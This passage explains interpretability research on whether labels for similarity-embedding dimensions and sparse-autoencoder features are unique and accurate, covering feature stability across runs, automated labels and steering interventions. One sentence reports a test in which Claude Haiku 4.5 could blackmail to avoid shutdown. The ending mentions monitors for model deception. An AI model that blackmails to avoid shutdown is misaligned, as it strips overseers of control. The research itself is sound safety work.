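Researchers could test whether a label predicts weights by giving people only the word and asking them to rate objects that the namers never saw. If a column labelled "food" included bread and apples but gave cake a weight of zero, people who read the label would rate cake highly, and that mismatch would count against the label. A second group could rate the same objects after seeing example photographs instead of the word. If their ratings matched the weights much better, the column would be understandable but the word would be a poor summary of it.

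The existing studies resemble the second half of this design more than the first. In both the 2020 study of the 49 object dimensions and the sorting experiment by Almeida and colleagues, people learned a dimension from examples, so their success is stronger evidence for the dimensions than for their labels.

Independent ratings can also test a label, provided that one column is compared with one rating. Mahner and colleagues used SRF's 268 word-association dimensions together to predict how people in another study had rated words on nine scales. Correlations ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for valence (how pleasant a word is). This is a strong result for the table as a whole, but it can't confirm the name of any single column because, like the prediction of object properties from SPoSE's weights, it would be unchanged by any rotation.

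Typicality ratings could help test whether a label is right. Zheng and colleagues report that SPoSE's dimensions help explain how typical people find an object of its category. If a dimension represents "vehicle", its weights should rise with people's ratings of how typical each vehicle is, so a car should have a higher weight than a raft. If the dimension actually represents "has wheels", a shopping trolley's weight would be too high for how typical a vehicle people consider it.

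Some labels are too vague to fail such a test. "Animate" could mean that something is alive, that it moves or that it acts on purpose. A toy train, for example, moves but is not alive. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* divides the idea into five dimensions and tests how much of people's similarity judgements each one explains beyond what the others explain. Participants arranged pictures by similarity before they rated them on the five dimensions, so the rating task could not influence the arrangements. A researcher who has only the label "animate" doesn't know which of the five a column represents.

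Properties occur together, so it is harder to show which one people use. The most direct method would be to change one property and see whether people's choices change. In the metal example, researchers could paint a wooden spoon silver, or show a metal spoon with and without a dull black coating. If the choices followed the shine, "shiny" would be the better label, even if "metallic" had predicted the dimension's weights for ordinary objects well.

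The THINGS research includes a rough version of this experiment. When people judged nouns instead of photographs, none of the dimensions covered colour or texture. If labels such as "red" had stood for categories that happen to contain red things, those dimensions should have appeared with nouns too. Their absence is fairly good evidence that the colour labels refer to something people saw in the photographs, though removing the photographs also removed every other visual property.

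### Using the weights instead of the word

The materials researchers accept that their labels are imperfect, and they warn against treating the most common label as a complete summary of a dimension. But they argue that the imperfection matters only if later studies rely on the words and ignore the weights.

For many purposes, a wrong label does not matter. In one analysis, researchers predicted each material's 36 weights from a neural network's response to its photograph, without using other photographs of the same material. Similarities calculated from the predicted weights had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the original embedding. For 48 new photographs, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.79. Renaming the "mineral" dimension "hard" would not have changed either correlation.

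The same defence applies to a brain study that uses a column's weights to predict activity. If the "mineral" column predicts a region's activity, that finding holds whatever the column is called. But the conclusion that the region responds to minerals depends on the label being correct, and the column may represent hardness or roughness instead.

Some research questions can't be answered without interpreting the dimensions. The finding that people rely more on semantic dimensions than VGG-16 does, for example, depends on someone deciding what each dimension means. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had experts do this, but also repeated the comparison with a language-based measure of meaning. They found a similar visual bias in the network, which makes it unlikely that the result came only from the experts' expectations.

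## The same problem in features inside neural networks

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual entries are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties than the vector has entries by giving each property a direction spread over many entries. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns such directions, called *features*. Researchers label features much as they label the dimensions of a similarity embedding, so they also need to know whether other features would fit the activations equally well and whether the labels are right.

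### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder calculates a strength $f_i$ for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $a_i$ in proportion to those strengths:

$$f = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\,a_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to bring $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The function $\sigma$ makes most strengths zero and none negative. In the popular TopK design, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. An older design sets only negative values to zero and adds a penalty, like SPoSE's, on the sum of the strengths.

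Suppose an activation vector has two entries and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same three directions, $b$ and $c$ are zero, and the encoder keeps only the largest strength. For the activation vector (−1.5, 1.3), the encoder's dot products are −1.5, 1.3 and 1.98. It keeps the third, so it represents the vector as feature 3 at strength 1.98. The decoder then returns 1.98 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1.58, 1.19), which is close to the original.

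Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 features for activation vectors with 512 entries, and in one setting kept 64 features active at a time.

Like a column of SPoSE weights, a feature's strengths are non-negative and mostly zero. But a feature also has a direction, which can include negative entries such as the −0.8 above. Features also usually outnumber the entries in the activation vector, whereas SPoSE has far fewer dimensions than objects.

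### Which uniqueness arguments carry over

SPoSE has a rotation problem because people's choices depend only on dot products between objects. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the activation vectors themselves, but that leaves a different kind of freedom. For any two features,

$$f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 = (f_1+f_2)\,a_1 + f_2\,(a_2-a_1)$$

The new strengths, $f_1+f_2$ and $f_2$, are never negative, and the new direction $a_2-a_1$ is allowed because directions can have negative entries. The swap works even if some activation vectors are pure examples of one feature, so the proof that pure objects fix the axes doesn't apply here. That proof relied on every alternative being a rotation.

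Sparsity usually rules out the swap, since the first new feature is active whenever either old feature was. But if the two old features always occur together, both versions have two active features, so counting active features doesn't favor either version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

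*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, a position paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), uses a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries (sets of feature directions) that have more features than each vector has entries. The theorem requires the *spark condition*, which means that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same vector. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reproduce a suitable set of examples exactly, they contain the same features, apart from order and scale.

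For $n$ features with $k$ active at a time, $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples are enough. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, that number has more than 360 digits, while a long training run uses only about 10 billion examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. For a small simulation with 16 features, 8 entries and 3 active features, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 for a TopK autoencoder to match the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. Real autoencoders also leave some error, so the theorem shows that a large dictionary can be unique but does not guarantee that any particular one is.

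The pure-object argument does carry over to *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to give similar outputs to two altered copies of the same image. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as in SPoSE, rotating all the outputs does not change a training objective that depends only on their dot products. If negative outputs are forbidden, training with one common objective is equivalent to factorising a matrix into a non-negative table times its transpose. The matrix records how often two images arise as copies of the same original. The solution is unique if every hidden class has at least one image that belongs only to that class.

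That theorem assumes that the network has as many outputs as there are hidden classes. Wang and colleagues believe networks generally have more outputs than classes, and an extra column always allows other solutions, as splitting the "food" column showed. Still, the constraint made the outputs easier to interpret. About 90% of them were zero for a typical image, and the images that activated a given output belonged to the same class more often than without the constraint.

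### Features from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by their encoder vectors and once by their directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

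Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. The cosine threshold of 0.7 is strict even though it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine below 0.1. When the researchers trained seven more autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues were more optimistic and argued that good design can make consistency between runs high. They urged researchers to report it as routinely as reconstruction error. Their best TopK autoencoder for Pythia 160M scored 0.80, but this is the average cosine between matched directions, not a share of features. The average includes partial matches and ignores the encoder. They also used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

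Two larger or more varied tests followed in 2026. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Lim and colleagues trained nine on the smaller Pythia 70M, three at each of three settings of $k$.

| Study | Model | Features | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One-to-one match of encoder and direction, cosine at least 0.7 | 42% |
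| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of directions after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% or more of the other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64%, 56% and 3% for $k$ = 64, 128 and 256 |

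The 2026 results make the 42% look less typical. In GPT-2, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of returning in another run, and only 10% of features almost never returned. Matching features one-to-one gave almost the same result as taking the best match for each feature. Dictionary size probably matters more, since Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

The number of active features, $k$, also matters. The spark condition requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible once $2k$ exceeds the number of entries in each direction. With 512 entries, $k = 256$ is at that limit, which may partly explain why stability fell to 3%. Training also went badly at this setting. Only 21% of the features were active often enough to measure properly, and about 16% of those were stable.

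Researchers disagree about which design is most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in the older design, which uses a penalty, against 52% with TopK at a similar sparsity, although the older design reproduced less of the variance (83% against 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found the older design more stable, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues' average includes rarely active features, which tend to match poorly and were more common in their version of the older design.

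More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never returned levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of fresh data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. It compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. With a variant of TopK, 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run.

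Even these figures may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared random seed had also helped an earlier study find matching features in different layers of Gemma 2.

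The 40 dimensions that Mahner and colleagues obtained from CLIP agreed well between runs, so instability does not seem to be a general property of representations in networks. Forty dimensions describe a representation much more coarsely than thousands of features do, and coarse structure may be easier to recover.

### Why some features do not return

Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which rarely reappeared pointed in different directions from run to run, but together occupied much the same part of activation space. They reproduced this effect with synthetic data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is close to the original rotation problem, since a run can find the right plane without finding the right axes in it.

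It is less clear how much of the instability in real models has this cause. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features return more often. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the one with closer neighbours in its own dictionary was the stable one about 82% of the time. They had expected the opposite, which is also what the explanation suggests, since twenty directions in one plane are close together. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a correlation of almost zero, so the features weren't just matching any nearby direction.

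The features that don't return also seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them from GPT-2's reconstructed activations, the model's predictions changed only slightly. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

### Larger dictionaries

A feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, much as a "dessert" dimension appeared in SPoSE when the dataset grew. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded from such changes that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues report that, in this work, features varied with dictionary size and could be merged across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose describe another experiment, in which training a second autoencoder on the features of the first broke them down further.

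Extra features also make runs differ even when every run has found the true features. Song and colleagues simulated data with 80 true features and gave the autoencoder 160. The learned features included close matches for the true ones, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because their extra features differed. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the well-matched features are wrong.

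*Absorption*, by contrast, could produce a misleading feature in every run. An autoencoder may have a general feature for words that start with L and a narrow one for "lion", and the general feature may stay inactive on "lion". Sparsity encourages this. Suppose "lake" has strength 1 on the general feature, and "lion" has strength 1 on both. The autoencoder can change the lion feature's direction to the sum of the two old directions and turn off the general feature for "lion". It then reproduces both words exactly as before, with one fewer active feature for "lion".

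The result resembles the "plain food" column. Adding plain foods could restore "food", but adding L words would not help here. Absorption affects only "lion", so the version with absorption is always sparser. Someone who looked only at the top examples would label the general feature "starts with L" and miss the exception for "lion". Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their autoencoders, but they note that the available measure wasn't designed for the kind of layer they studied.

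### Labels written by language models

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to name, so researchers use a language model to write descriptions. The model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict which new passages also activate the feature. For each feature, Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the features below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

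This is a better test than asking people to agree on a name, because it uses passages that did not contribute to the description. But, as in the intruder test, the score depends on the researchers' choice of wrong answers, which here are the inactive passages. If a feature responds only to the word "the" in contracts, the label "legal language" would still separate contracts from random web text very well. Testing it on legal passages in which the feature is inactive would show that the label is too broad.

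A high score also doesn't mean that a feature will reappear in another run. One feature, described as definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, scored 0.91. Its partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.27 with it and was described as punctuation and short connecting words. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better scores. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the descriptions of features that rarely reappeared and in 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

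Features' labels agree much more when their directions are similar. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with a cosine of about 0.1 averaged 1.7. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from the middle of the range, in which a feature described as medical terms was matched with one described as mathematical expressions, code and lists.

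The strongest evidence for caution about these scores comes from untrained networks. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and still got plausible automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, and its features could also score highly. However, few of them reappeared when the autoencoder was refitted from a different starting point, whereas many features of the trained GPT-2 did.

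Some of the labels for the random network may be correct. Even random weights give different words different activation vectors, so a feature can respond reliably to one word or a group of words. "Fires on the word *river*" would then be an accurate description, but not evidence that the network had learned anything about rivers. This differs from the easily named factors that Armstrong and Soelberg found in random numbers, which contained no pattern for a label to describe.

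Labels also depend on the text that researchers search. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a clear meaning, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Testing a label on new passages from the first dataset would not reveal this problem.

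### Testing a label by changing the feature

Similarity researchers can change a picture and see whether people's choices change, but they can't directly change a dimension in someone's mind. In a network, researchers can alter a feature's strength, pass the altered activation vector to the later layers and see how the output changes. This is the main advantage of working with networks, because it can show whether the network uses the property that the label names.

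Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested two features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both were active on the word "green", had similar top examples and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and inhibited one feature, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other did not change that answer, but this second feature was connected to later features for colour codes. When the question was about the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). "Green" was a reasonable label for both features, but it did not describe what either one did.

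Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer, and scored the correct feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). A random order would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
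|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using top examples, the usual basis for a label, was barely better than guessing. The researchers tested only ten groups and chose ones that were hard to tell apart, so the result doesn't mean that top examples are useless in general. But differences between similar-looking features can matter in practice. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, only one of several "desperation" features made the model do so when strengthened.

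When an intervention has no effect, the label may still be right, because the prompt may not require that feature. The hex-code feature would have seemed useless if Goel and colleagues had asked only about grass. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output in the tested cases, but the direction may also affect outputs that nobody measured.

Interventions also can't show that a dictionary is the only correct one. Suppose a network had separate directions for metal and wood. A rotated set of axes could instead include a single direction from wood to metal. Pushing the network's activations along that direction would still make its output mention metal more and wood less, as the label "metal versus wood" predicts.

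Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues support the view that quite different dictionaries can be about equally good for controlling a model. In one test, they removed features linked to one class of text and measured whether the effect was confined to that class. The scores hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens, although very few features in the smallest TopK-type run closely matched those in the largest.

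### Neurons as an alternative

Some researchers now doubt that a second dictionary is necessary. Many layers apply a function such as "replace negative values with zero" to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons first changes the result. For example, the function turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate them by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The network's calculations therefore single out the neurons as axes, whereas similarity judgements cannot single out SPoSE's dimensions.

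In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can usually interpret these axes. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined (each neuron's positive and negative sides count separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both models and tools have improved since then. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how strictly "one thing" is defined and how many weak activations are included.

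Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results make neurons a serious alternative to learned features, but they don't show that another network trained from a different initialisation would have the same neurons.

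### Complete accounts and practical uses

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its main aim of fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team has shifted towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

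These are decisions about which research is most useful, so they are weak evidence about whether a unique set of features exists. They do make the answer matter less. A monitor that detects deception could use any of several equally good dictionaries, as long as it works on new cases where researchers know whether the model was deceptive. A claim to have listed all the features a network uses would need stronger evidence, showing that the list is unique.
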